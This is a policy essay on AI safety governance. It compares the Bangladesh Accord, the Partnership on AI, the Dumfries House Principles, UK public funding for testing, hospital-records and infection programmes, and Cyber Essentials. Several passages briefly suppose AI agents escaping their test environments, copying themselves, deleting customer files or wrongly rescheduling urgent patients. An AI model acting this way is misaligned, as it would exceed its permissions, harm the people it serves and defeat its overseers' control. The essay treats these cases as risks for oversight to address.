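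Better safety may also have harmed people whom neither programme represented. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) estimate that Bangladesh had substantially fewer garment factories and jobs than it would otherwise have had. They compare the country with a weighted mix of others, so they can't separate the Accord's effects from the Alliance's. A union that represents current workers may give less weight to the interests of people who would have found jobs in factories that closed.

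An AI programme could copy the Accord's arbitration clause fairly easily, but finding someone to invoke it would be harder, because few employees of AI companies belong to a union. A programme could give the right to invoke it to an elected staff committee, or to large customers, since the Accord's power over factories came from the factories' customers. Banks and hospitals, for example, might agree to buy only from developers that accept arbitration over missed safety deadlines.

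### The Partnership on AI

AI already has a long-running multi-stakeholder body, the Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 and promised non-corporate members equal representation on its board. It has since grown to more than 100 members, including universities, news organisations and campaign groups.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it gave civil society's shrinking role there as one reason. It had also found no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members included companies that sold the technology. Equal numbers on the board had not given Access Now the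 influence over companies that it wanted.

The Partnership's later work partly addresses this question. In November 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm and so does not depend on companies to disclose their own failures. In 2021 it published guidance on treating data-labelling workers fairly, which DeepMind then tried out in its own research. This is a small but concrete example of a company changing its practice to protect people who had no say.

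In 2023 the Partnership published two sets of shared protocols. The first covers AI-generated images, audio and video, and its original supporters included OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and the human-rights group WITNESS. Supporters publish case studies of how they apply it. The second covers the deployment of foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. It recommends stronger safeguards for more capable models, and its recommendations also depend on how a developer releases the model.

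The case studies address Access Now's complaint better than the protocols do, because they require a company to explain itself in public. But the company writes its own account, and the Partnership cannot fine it or stop it from releasing its model, so the Partnership is closer to consultation than to the Accord.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most prominent recent attempt to include people outside the companies in discussions about AI began in September 2026, when King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported plans for about 30 guests from the industry. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) reported that people from civil society and government also took part. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international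 affairs, then ran confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December.

News reports differ on how far the companies committed themselves to the principles. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that leading technology firms "agreed" them, while Freedom Bunker reports that none formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies as contributors to the text, but does not mention signatures or a promise to comply. It is therefore safest to say that the companies helped develop the principles and their representatives publicly supported them.

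Most of the principles are broad. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. AI should work for the good of humans and nature, it should be safe, truthful and open to scrutiny by design, and everyone should get a fair share of its gains and costs. Developers should be cautious with the most advanced systems, and nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology. AI should also create more fulfilling work and widen access to education.

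A few passages are more specific. Freedom Bunker reports that the text requires humans to make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or liberty, and that their approval must be more than ceremonial. The text also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself without human direction. An auditor could check some of this, for instance by counting how often hospital staff overrule an AI system that recommends refusing treatment. But the principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, so nobody has to collect these figures.

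The Ditchley Foundation says the principles aim to offer values and limits for judging choices, not "to prescribe a regulatory system". Demis Hassabis valued this approach because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper human questions, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Such a text can be useful if it gets rivals talking or gives politicians common ground. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV. The red lines might be a starting point for that agreement.

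It is harder to tell whether outsiders influenced the text. The Ditchley Foundation lists government, academia, civil society and philanthropy among the contributors, but the only organisations it names there are technology companies. The King said he had heard of intense debates and some disagreement, according to Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*. Because the talks were confidential, the public can't know whether, for example, a campaign group asked for a reporting requirement and was refused.

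Sir John Lazar, who heads the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers must turn them into practice. For him that means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and being ready to step in when something goes wrong. A programme could apply this by requiring each developer to name, by a set date, the person who can shut down a deployed model.

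### The costs of including more people

Agreement gets harder as more people need to approve a text. If each participant independently has a 95% chance of accepting a demanding sentence, a group of six will all accept it about 74% of the time, but a group of thirty will do so only about 21% of the time. Drafters who need everyone's approval may therefore replace "report within four days" with "report promptly". Wide consultation also takes time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI involved roughly a thousand participants and came out about two months late.

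The Accord shows that an agreement with many members can still be specific. Unions and labour groups had negotiated an earlier version with a few companies before Rana Plaza collapsed, and other companies joined once the agreement was largely finished. A small group of companies and outsiders can draft the requirements, and other companies can then decide whether to accept them. This works less well if the small group leaves out the people with the most to lose.

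Unequal resources are harder to deal with. Suppose a programme has five working groups that each meet every two weeks, and each meeting takes two hours plus four hours of preparation. Taking part in all five would take 780 hours a year, almost half of a full-time job. A large developer can divide that work among its lawyers and engineers. A campaign group with six staff may have to choose one working group and miss the decisions in the other four. Paying participants for their time would help, as long as the companies can't stop paying a group that criticises them.

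Some decisions are too urgent or sensitive for wide consultation. Engineers who discover that an agent can escape its test environment need to fix the fault that day, and circulating the details widely could help an attacker. Outsiders are more useful in deciding beforehand which tests are too dangerous to run, and in checking afterwards that the repair worked. Unions, researchers and affected groups should choose their own representatives for this work, because companies could otherwise fill the outside seats with people who are unlikely to object.

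## What does public money add?

Governments can pay researchers, unions and campaign groups for the time they spend on a safety programme. Public money can also pay for:

- research and tools that every company can use
- a tester that doesn't depend on the companies for its income
- help for organisations that can't afford a safety practice
- rewards for organisations that reach a milestone

In each case the government may pay for something that would have happened anyway. The best evidence on this comes from health care, where governments have spent heavily on spreading new practices and researchers could sometimes compare hospitals inside a programme with those outside it.

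### Shared tools

Suppose twenty firms each need a suite of tests for dangerous capabilities, and each suite costs £10 million to build. Building them separately would cost £200 million. If the firms shared one suite that cost £4 million a year to run, and each spent £1 million adapting it to its own systems, the total after three years would be £42 million. The real saving would be larger, because twenty separate suites would have running costs too.

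The firms could build the suite together without a government, but each would be tempted to free-ride. Public money avoids that problem. An existing example is Inspect, free software for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the annual report of the UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), Inspect has become an international reference point for AI evaluations, but AISI is part of DSIT, so this is not an independent assessment.

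The £200 million figure overstates the saving if most firms would never have built a suite. If only five firms would have built one, their separate suites would have cost £50 million to build, not much more than the shared suite costs over three years. The main benefit would then be that fifteen more firms can test their models.

Firms also have different needs. A company that sells coding agents has to know whether they will delete a customer's files, while a company that makes a medical chatbot worries more that it will recommend the wrong dose. A shared test suite can cover dangers common to most models, but each firm still has to write tests for its own product.

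A company that knows the shared test can also prepare for it. In 2017 the US Justice Department accused eClinicalWorks, which makes software for medical records, of cheating on a government certification test. The software was supposed to find any drug in a complete database. According to the department, the company had instead typed the 16 drug codes that the test required into the software. eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. An AI developer could train a model on published test questions, so whoever runs a shared test needs to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

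The remaining problem is that everyone who relies on one suite misses the same flaws. Suppose a suite has an 80% chance of revealing a flaw that all twenty firms' models share. If every firm uses that suite, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the flaw. With three equally good, independent suites, the chance falls to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), provided that whoever finds the flaw tells the others. Real teams read the same research and would miss some of the same flaws, so the true figure would be between 0.8% and 20%. Building three suites would cost £30 million, far less than building twenty.

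### A neutral tester

A publicly funded tester doesn't lose income when it reports bad news, unlike an auditor that the company chooses and pays. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT.

Good tests can be expensive to run. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones can underestimate what a model can do. A tester with £30 million a year for evaluations could spend £1 million on each of 30 models or £5 million on each of six. If it tests all 30 cheaply, it may declare a dangerous model safe.

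More money doesn't give a tester access to models, however, since AISI still needs the developer's consent.

### Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records

The largest test of paying for milestones is a US programme called Meaningful Use. In 2008, about 9% of US hospitals had at least a basic electronic health record system. In 2009, Congress agreed to pay hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, provided they used certified software in specified ways.

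The programme had three stages. From 2011, Stage 1 required hospitals and doctors to record information such as medications and allergies electronically. Under Stage 2, from 2014, they were expected to use the records more in treatment and to exchange information with patients and other providers. Stage 3, which was optional in 2017 and compulsory later, focused on better results for patients. The requirements also became stricter. Stage 1 required at least one electronic medication order for more than 30% of patients on medication, while Stage 2 required more than 60% of all medication orders to be electronic.

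The programme began with payments and added penalties later. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years through Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, and many hospitals received millions. From 2015, Medicare reduced its normal payments to doctors and hospitals that had not met the requirements. *Death by 1,000 Clicks* (Schulte and Fry, 2019), a journalistic investigation, put the programme's cost at $36 billion.

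*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) estimated how much of the growth the programme caused. Congress had left out some kinds of hospital, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, so these could serve as a comparison group. The table shows the average yearly rise, in percentage points, in the share of hospitals with electronic records.

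| Hospitals | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Not eligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adler-Milstein and Jha attribute the difference between the two changes, 7.9 points a year before rounding, to the programme. The effect is large, and the evidence for it is better than any that exists for an AI pledge. Their estimate assumes that eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up only as much as the others. That may be wrong, because general and psychiatric hospitals need different software, and software companies had more reason to design products for hospitals that could claim the money.

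The estimate also shows how much of the money went to hospitals that didn't need persuading. If a government pays *P* to each of *N* adopters, and *M* of them would have adopted anyway, the cost of each additional adopter is:

*P* × *N* / (*N* − *M*)

If the programme caused 7.9 of every 14.2 adoptions, each additional adoption cost about 1.8 times the payment to one hospital. The true figure is higher, because hospitals that already had electronic records could claim the payment too.

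Adoption did not guarantee that the records were useful. One purpose of the records was to let a hospital see what another hospital had done for a patient. But Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein (2017) found that in 2015 only about 30% of hospitals could electronically find, send and receive patients' information and integrate it into their own records.

Safety improved slowly as well. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) analysed a test of whether hospitals' systems would warn doctors about dangerous orders. Hospitals entered orders for imaginary patients, based on real orders that had injured or killed people. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, so the average system still missed about a third of the problems. These hospitals had volunteered for the test, so a typical hospital may have done worse.

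Doctors largely reported their own compliance, and this weak checking also wasted money. Federal auditors examined 100 doctors and other professionals who had been paid between 2011 and 2014, and found that 14 had not met the requirements. From this sample they estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, about 12% of what it gave such professionals.

The law also paid for 62 regional centres that helped small practices choose and install software. Such help may suit small AI companies better than a reward, since a company with ten staff may not know how to prepare for an audit even if it can afford one. For larger companies, a government could hold back most of the payment until an external auditor confirms that the safety practice works.

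### The Michigan intensive-care programme

A programme in Michigan called Keystone got better results from simpler practices. Patients in intensive care often need a central line, a tube that delivers drugs into a large vein. If bacteria enter the blood through the tube, the infection can be fatal. With money from a federal health research agency, Peter Pronovost and his colleagues recruited 108 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, and asked staff to follow five practices:

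- wash their hands
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant
- cover themselves and the patient with sterile barriers while inserting the line
- avoid the groin, and preferably insert the line under the collarbone
- remove lines that the patient no longer needs

Each unit also stocked a cart with the necessary equipment, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported results for 103 units. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half of the units reported no infections.

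The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Later work supports a real effect. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. It also cites a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others nearby. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, but deaths within 30 days did not.

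### Why was England's result less clear?

England copied the programme between April 2009 and March 2011 as Matching Michigan. The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran it in about 200 adult intensive care units, nearly all in the country. The first group of adult units started with an average of 3.7 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use. By the end, the average across all adult units was 1.48, a fall of 60%.

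The units joined in four successive groups, so Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) could compare units that had joined with those still waiting. Infection rates were falling just as fast in the waiting units, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after taking part. The programme did not target infections that patients had picked up outside intensive care, but those fell just as fast too. As with Responsible Care, figures for members alone would have looked like a clear success.

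The comparison may understate the programme's effect, since units waiting to join could hear about the programme and start early. A new national focus on infection could also have helped every unit at once.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied what had happened inside the units. They spent about 910 hours observing work in 19 of them, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Of those 17, staff in one said the programme had transformed their work. In five it had boosted existing efforts, and in 11 it had changed little.

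The two programmes differed in several ways that might explain this:

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Starting infection rate | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group |
| Practices | New to the units as a checklist | Mostly government policy since 2007 |
| Leader | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Meetings | All units together every six months | Two training events for each group |
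| Who counted infections | Infection specialists from outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |

English units had less room to improve. In any month, almost two-thirds reported no infections. Staff in many units felt they had already solved the problem, and in one unit someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

They also saw the programme as another order from above. Hospitals had faced years of infection targets, and some staff suspected that officials would use their figures to shame them, despite assurances that the data were only for learning. Because the groups met so rarely, most staff believed their own unit's practices were normal.

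Many units adopted only part of the programme. All 17 set up a way to collect infection data, but for the 11 that changed little, this was their main or only response. Only two units consistently used the checklist while inserting a line, as intended. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only gloves because a senior colleague worked that way and would not allow anything else.

The transformed unit had tried and failed to reduce infections before. When it measured its infection rate, staff were shocked by how high the rate was. A young consultant then made every doctor, including himself and the other consultants, follow the same rules. He also asked senior nurses to watch and interrupt if they saw a mistake. After these changes, the unit's infections fell to zero.

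This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers visited each unit at one point in time and could not verify its infection figures. Nobody had observed the Michigan units in the same way, so the account of why Michigan succeeded is partly a theory that Dixon-Woods, Pronovost and others wrote afterwards. Julian Bion, the clinical lead of Matching Michigan, co-authored the study.

England did gain a better way of measuring these infections. It had no national figures on them before the programme, and *Matching Michigan* revealed large differences in how units detected and reported them. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* explains that a group of medical organisations set up a standard national system in response. No single hospital had much reason to build such a shared system.

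An AI programme could deliberately use a staggered start like England's. If thirty companies want publicly funded help with isolating their test environments and the coordinating body can help only ten a year, the body could choose the order by lottery and collect incident figures from all thirty from the first day. The companies still waiting would provide a comparison with those already helped. This method would suit modest improvements, but it would be irresponsible to withhold a basic protection from a developer running dangerous tests.

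### What are governments spending on AI safety?

DSIT's budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 includes £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Budget confirmed it four days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury's announcement gave no period for the extra money. If the money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

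The UK also funds work outside the institute's own teams. Through the Alignment Project, the government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million to study how to keep AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. Another fund paid for research on the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems. A 2025 government roadmap promised an innovation fund for AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy. Ministers also plan to develop a profession of AI assurers with its own code of ethics.

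| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240m | Budgeted |
| AISI, additional | £120m | Announced October 2026 |
| Alignment Project | £15m at launch | Announced 2025, with outside partners |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11m | Announced September 2025 |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | Announced March 2025 |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate incidents involving rogue agents | £40m | Announced October 2026 |

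Adding these amounts together could count some money twice, because some of the grants may come out of AISI's budget. None of the amounts is a record of money spent. DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 break down £15.5 billion of spending by budget line but do not list AISI separately. Future spending may be harder to trace, because the government's official AI Security Institute page places the institute in the Cabinet Office, while DSIT's report treats it as part of DSIT.

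The October package also included £60 million for a scheme in which the government buys new technology from British companies. HM Treasury says the scheme will cover health and care as well as AI security and assurance, so only part of that money is for safety.

Figures for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are older and smaller. For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for setting up the unit, then called the AI Safety Institute. Actual spending may have been lower, and the figure is a poor guide to the unit's present budget. But the limit helps explain why some people planning an industry standards body doubted the unit could keep up with new models.

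### Dependence on politics

A government that funds a testing body can also decide what it tests. The minister responsible for AISI, Kyle (2025), told Parliament that he had renamed it from the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025 to reflect its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. The UK government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower remit may produce better work on the gravest dangers, but it will give little help to people denied jobs by biased hiring systems.

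The US government changed its institute's name and purpose four months later. The commerce secretary said earlier administrations had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A company that had prepared for one administration's tests could not assume the next would want them.

Funding can also depend on what is in the news. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the additional £120 million alongside months of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a rush to repair flaws that AI had found in PHP, a widely used programming language. A testing body needs steady funding to keep skilled staff, and it does its most useful work before an incident. A budget fixed for four years offers some protection. A law setting out AISI's duties would offer more, because ministers could not change those duties without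 Parliament.

### Should the companies pay?

Frontier developers can afford to pay for testing. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* notes that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. The additional money for AISI, about $160 million, would cover those expenses for roughly five days.

Developers also benefit from public testing, because it can find faults they missed and reassure their customers. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the industry body techUK says it had asked the government to give AISI more money and calls the increase "a welcome win". The spending can still be justified, because the public benefits too. But if a developer cuts its own testing because AISI will do it, public money only replaces private money.

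Companies share the cost of some projects. Greenberg reports in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* that Anthropic and Amazon are partners in the Alignment Project. The government gave its Laboratory for AI Security Research an initial £8.22 million and invited companies to add to it, according to Sims in the trade magazine *Security Matters*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new government laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. This is twice the laboratory's £100 million of public money, although the credits cost the companies less than their face value. Such gifts can save taxpayers money, but a company can stop giving, and a laboratory that depends on a company's models may be reluctant to criticise them.

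A compulsory levy would avoid most of this. Suppose a public tester needs £90 million a year and each developer pays in proportion to the computing power it uses for training. A developer with 30% of the total would pay £27 million, and one with 0.1% would pay £90,000. Developers could not free-ride by refusing to pay, or punish the tester for a bad report by withdrawing funding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates.

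A levy can give the companies that pay it influence over how the work is done. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviewing new medicines. The money let the agency hire more reviewers and reach decisions faster. But Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated performance goals that include review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved just before their deadlines were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. A levy on AI developers should therefore fund the tester without giving the developers a say in its deadlines.

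## How do safety practices reach companies that only use AI?

Public testing and industry standards deal mainly with developers, but most organisations that use AI never train a model. Even the companies that run Britain's essential services mostly buy AI instead of building it, according to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*.

A deployer usually can't inspect how a developer trained a model, but it controls which data the model can read, which actions the model can take without approval, who supervises it and what happens after a mistake. The developer can't make these decisions well on the deployer's behalf, because risk depends on how the model is used. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* gives the example of a tool that drafts marketing emails one moment and assesses job applicants the next.

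### Dividing the work in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book, move and cancel patients' appointments. The developer and the hospital could divide the duties like this:

| Duty | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the model for dangerous behaviour and discloses known weaknesses | Tests the agent on made-up bookings, including urgent ones |
| Permissions | Provides limits that the agent can't override | Gives the agent the calendar but not patients' full medical notes |
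| Data | States what it stores and whether it trains on it | Decides which records to share |
| Human oversight | Provides logs and a way to stop the agent | Names the staff who approve changes to urgent appointments |
| Updates | Gives notice before changing the model | Repeats its tests before accepting the change |
| Incidents | Repairs faults in the model and warns other customers | Stops the agent, contacts patients and books by hand |

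Suppose the agent moves an appointment for a patient with suspected cancer from next week to next March. If the hospital had told the agent never to move urgent appointments, the developer needs to find out why the agent moved this one. If nobody had told the agent which appointments were urgent, the hospital needs to change its instructions. Either way, the hospital could have prevented the delay by not giving the agent the ability to move urgent appointments.

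Staff can review only the urgent changes. If the agent changes 1,000 appointments a week, 100 of them urgent, and gets 0.5% wrong, it makes about 26 mistakes a year in urgent changes. If staff catch 90% of these, about three a year get through. That catch rate may be optimistic, because people who approve hundreds of correct changes tend to stop looking closely.

Often a third company builds the scheduling product on top of the developer's model. Participants at a 2024 workshop described in Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* recommended different tests for developers, companies that adapt models, and companies that build models into products. They wanted the last group to keep retesting, because models change after the sale.

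### Four ways to pass a requirement on

The hospital can use its contract to require, for example, test results, 30 days' notice of any change to the model, and a report within a day of any incident. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it. The scheduling company can't keep a promise to give the hospital 30 days' notice if the developer hasn't promised it any. Small customers also have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. If those terms cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees of £100,000 and a bad update causes £2 million of harm, the hospital bears the other £1.9 million.

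A purchasing rule sets the same condition for many suppliers. Since 2014 the UK government has required suppliers bidding for certain contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials cybersecurity certificate or show equivalent protection. The government's *PPN 014 Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025) applies the rule to central government and National Health Service (NHS) bodies. It covers contracts in which a supplier handles citizens' personal information, so it would probably cover the hospital's scheduling company.

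The same document describes several gaps in the rule. The certificate does not cover the particular product a supplier sells, and a supplier can limit the certificate to part of its business. The certificate also doesn't extend to other companies that receive the data, so a certified scheduling company could send patients' names to an uncertified one. A company that neglects its software updates may stop meeting the standard long before its certificate expires.

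Insurers can make a safety practice a condition of cover or charge less to companies that follow it. Any discount has to be large enough to matter, since £5,000 off won't persuade a hospital to spend £50,000 on safeguards it doesn't otherwise want. Insurers also have little history of AI claims to base prices on, and they can avoid the problem by refusing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Such an exclusion may make customers more careful, but it doesn't specify which safety practices they should adopt.

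Certification lets a supplier pay for one examination and show the result to every customer. If 40 hospitals each sent the scheduling company a 200-question form, its staff would have to answer 8,000 questions, many of them the same. techUK argues that reusable evidence can cut costs for both buyers and suppliers. Certification fails when the certificate doesn't cover what the buyer needs to know, and a buyer who reads only the title can easily miss this.

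### Cyber Essentials: who takes part?

Cyber Essentials, a cybersecurity scheme the UK government launched in June 2014, has a longer record than any AI scheme for deployers. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malicious software, and prompt updates. At the basic level, a company completes a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an independent certifier checks the answers. At the higher level, called Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. Certificates at both levels last a year.

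Companies obtained about 500 certificates a month in January 2017 and more than 3,500 in February 2024, according to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* gives a total of 61,430 for the year to June 2026. That total counts many organisations twice, because every company with a Plus certificate must also hold a basic one. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) more sensibly counts 46,245 basic certificates, of which 15,185 led to Plus:

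| Employees | Basic certificates | As a share of businesses that size | Went on to Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 52% | 50% |
| 50–249 | 9,151 | 24% | 40% |
| 10–49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 30% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 28% |

The third column is CyberSmart's estimate. It is probably too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates and because public bodies and charities can hold them too but are left out of the business count. CyberSmart is a cybersecurity company that has signed a government pledge to promote the scheme, though the certificate counts come from official data.

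Purchasing requirements have helped the scheme grow. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certified organisations said they first joined mainly because government contracts required it. Among applications in the year to June 2026, which were mostly renewals, about 11% gave a government contract as the reason and 12% a commercial one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that no organisation applied because a customer had asked, but CyberSmart points out that this answer dropped to zero in 2024, which suggests the form had changed.

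Requirements are less likely to reach companies further down a supply chain. Only 15% of the certified organisations in DSIT's survey required their own suppliers to hold a certificate. If that rate held at every level, a requirement the NHS placed on one company would have a 15% chance of reaching its supplier and about a 2% chance of reaching that supplier's own supplier.

The government is trying to change this through a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which more than 60 businesses had signed by July 2026. Signatories agree to require Cyber Essentials from suppliers where the risk justifies it, according to DSIT's *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge*. ITPro's *UK’s Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up* reports that the government invited 39 of its most important suppliers to sign, but only a little over half had done so. Many companies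 also don't know enough about their suppliers to judge the risk. Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK’s SMEs are breached* (2026) describes a government survey in which only 28% of businesses had formally assessed their suppliers in the past year.

### Does Cyber Essentials make companies safer?

Certification probably helps, but the official evaluation can't show by how much. Researchers working for DSIT surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the five protections worked against common attacks, and 76% said they had taken further precautions.

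The comparison group weakens these results. Organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident as certified ones in their security and their understanding of it, which the researchers attribute partly to overconfidence. Certified organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have put the protections in place anyway, and the researchers warn that these organisations may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers did not try to count successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and companies may hide them.

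Two other kinds of evidence are more encouraging. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based weaknesses tested. This shows that the protections can work, but not that certified companies maintain them all year. Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. Among organisations with the same insurance policy, those with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022. A later figure is 92%, which a minister cited in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme works.

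The 92% figure doesn't prove that certification caused the whole difference in claims, because it may partly reflect selection bias. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 uncertified companies make a claim, compared with 4 of every 1,000 certified ones, which is 92% fewer. If every 1,000 certified companies would have made only 20 claims without the scheme, it prevented 16 claims, not 46. That would still be a very good result for a certificate that costs a small company £300 to £500 plus tax.

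The government missed a chance to better measure the effect of certification in November 2026, when it offered small firms a 75% discount on it. Firms get the discount in the order they apply, according to LBC's *‘Vulnerable’ SMEs to get discount on Government-backed cyber security scheme*. If more firms applied than the fund could support, a lottery would have allowed a fair comparison between the firms that got the discount and those that didn't.

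### Staged AI schemes for deployers

AI has no equivalent of Cyber Essentials with comparable figures. Governments and industry groups have instead produced guidance, test tools and pledges.

AI Forum New Zealand's *AI Ready Pathway* is for organisations just starting to govern their use of AI. Its eight practices include writing an AI policy, listing every AI system in use, assessing their risks and deciding where people must oversee them. Each practice has an output that someone could check, such as training records. The Forum's *AI Trusted Pathway* is for advanced organisations, which should keep records ready for an audit and give people a way to appeal against AI decisions. An organisation chooses its own pathway, and the Forum sets no dates for moving from one to the next.

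Australia's guidance divides each of six practices into "getting started" and "next steps". For testing, for example, an organisation starts by asking its supplier for proof, running its own tests and monitoring the system. Later, it tries to break the system and considers hiring an independent tester. The hospital shouldn't use this version alone, because it is meant for low-risk and early uses of AI. Australia has more detailed guidance for riskier uses.

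In 2022 Singapore's government launched a pilot of AI Verify, a toolkit that combines technical tests with questions about how a company manages AI. In 2023 it made the toolkit free for anyone to use and modify. Companies can test themselves, and there is no pass mark. In 2025 an assurance pilot paired 17 organisations already using generative AI, including Changi General Hospital, with 16 specialist testing companies. Participants learned that general benchmarks often missed the risks that mattered in a particular use, and that testers sometimes had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. This pilot had no comparison group and did not measure whether testing prevented harm.

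The European Commission's AI Pact asks companies to prepare for the EU's AI Act before its duties apply. To join, a company pledges to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems that the Act is likely to classify as high-risk, and teach its staff about AI. More than 100 companies signed at the launch in September 2024. Companies can make extra pledges, but they don't have to do more each year.

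| Scheme | Entry requirement | Stages | Participation | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's pathways | None | From AI Ready to AI Trusted | No figures given | None given |
| Australia's guidance | None | Two for each practice | No figures given | None given |
| Singapore's assurance pilot | A generative AI application in use | A pilot, then a continuing programme | 17 deployers, 16 testers | Lessons about testing, but not about harm |
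| EU AI Pact | Three pledges | None | Over 100 companies at launch | Companies' own accounts only |

None of the four schemes has both a deadline for each stage and a penalty for missing it, so they are not complete phased programmes. They may still help organisations that want to improve but don't know where to start.

### What does ISO/IEC 42001 certification show?

AI Forum New Zealand suggests that advanced organisations consider certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor checks that the organisation has a working system for managing AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. For example, if a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule patients, a certificate would show that the hospital has a process for finding and correcting problems with the agent. The auditor doesn't have to test whether the agent delays urgent patients,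 so the certificate would not show that the agent is safe.

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests caution about relying on such certificates. DSIT's evaluators surveyed a small sample of 53 organisations that had certificates for ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, but not for Cyber Essentials. Although these organisations had passed an audit of how they managed security, 42% said they met only some of the five basic protections.

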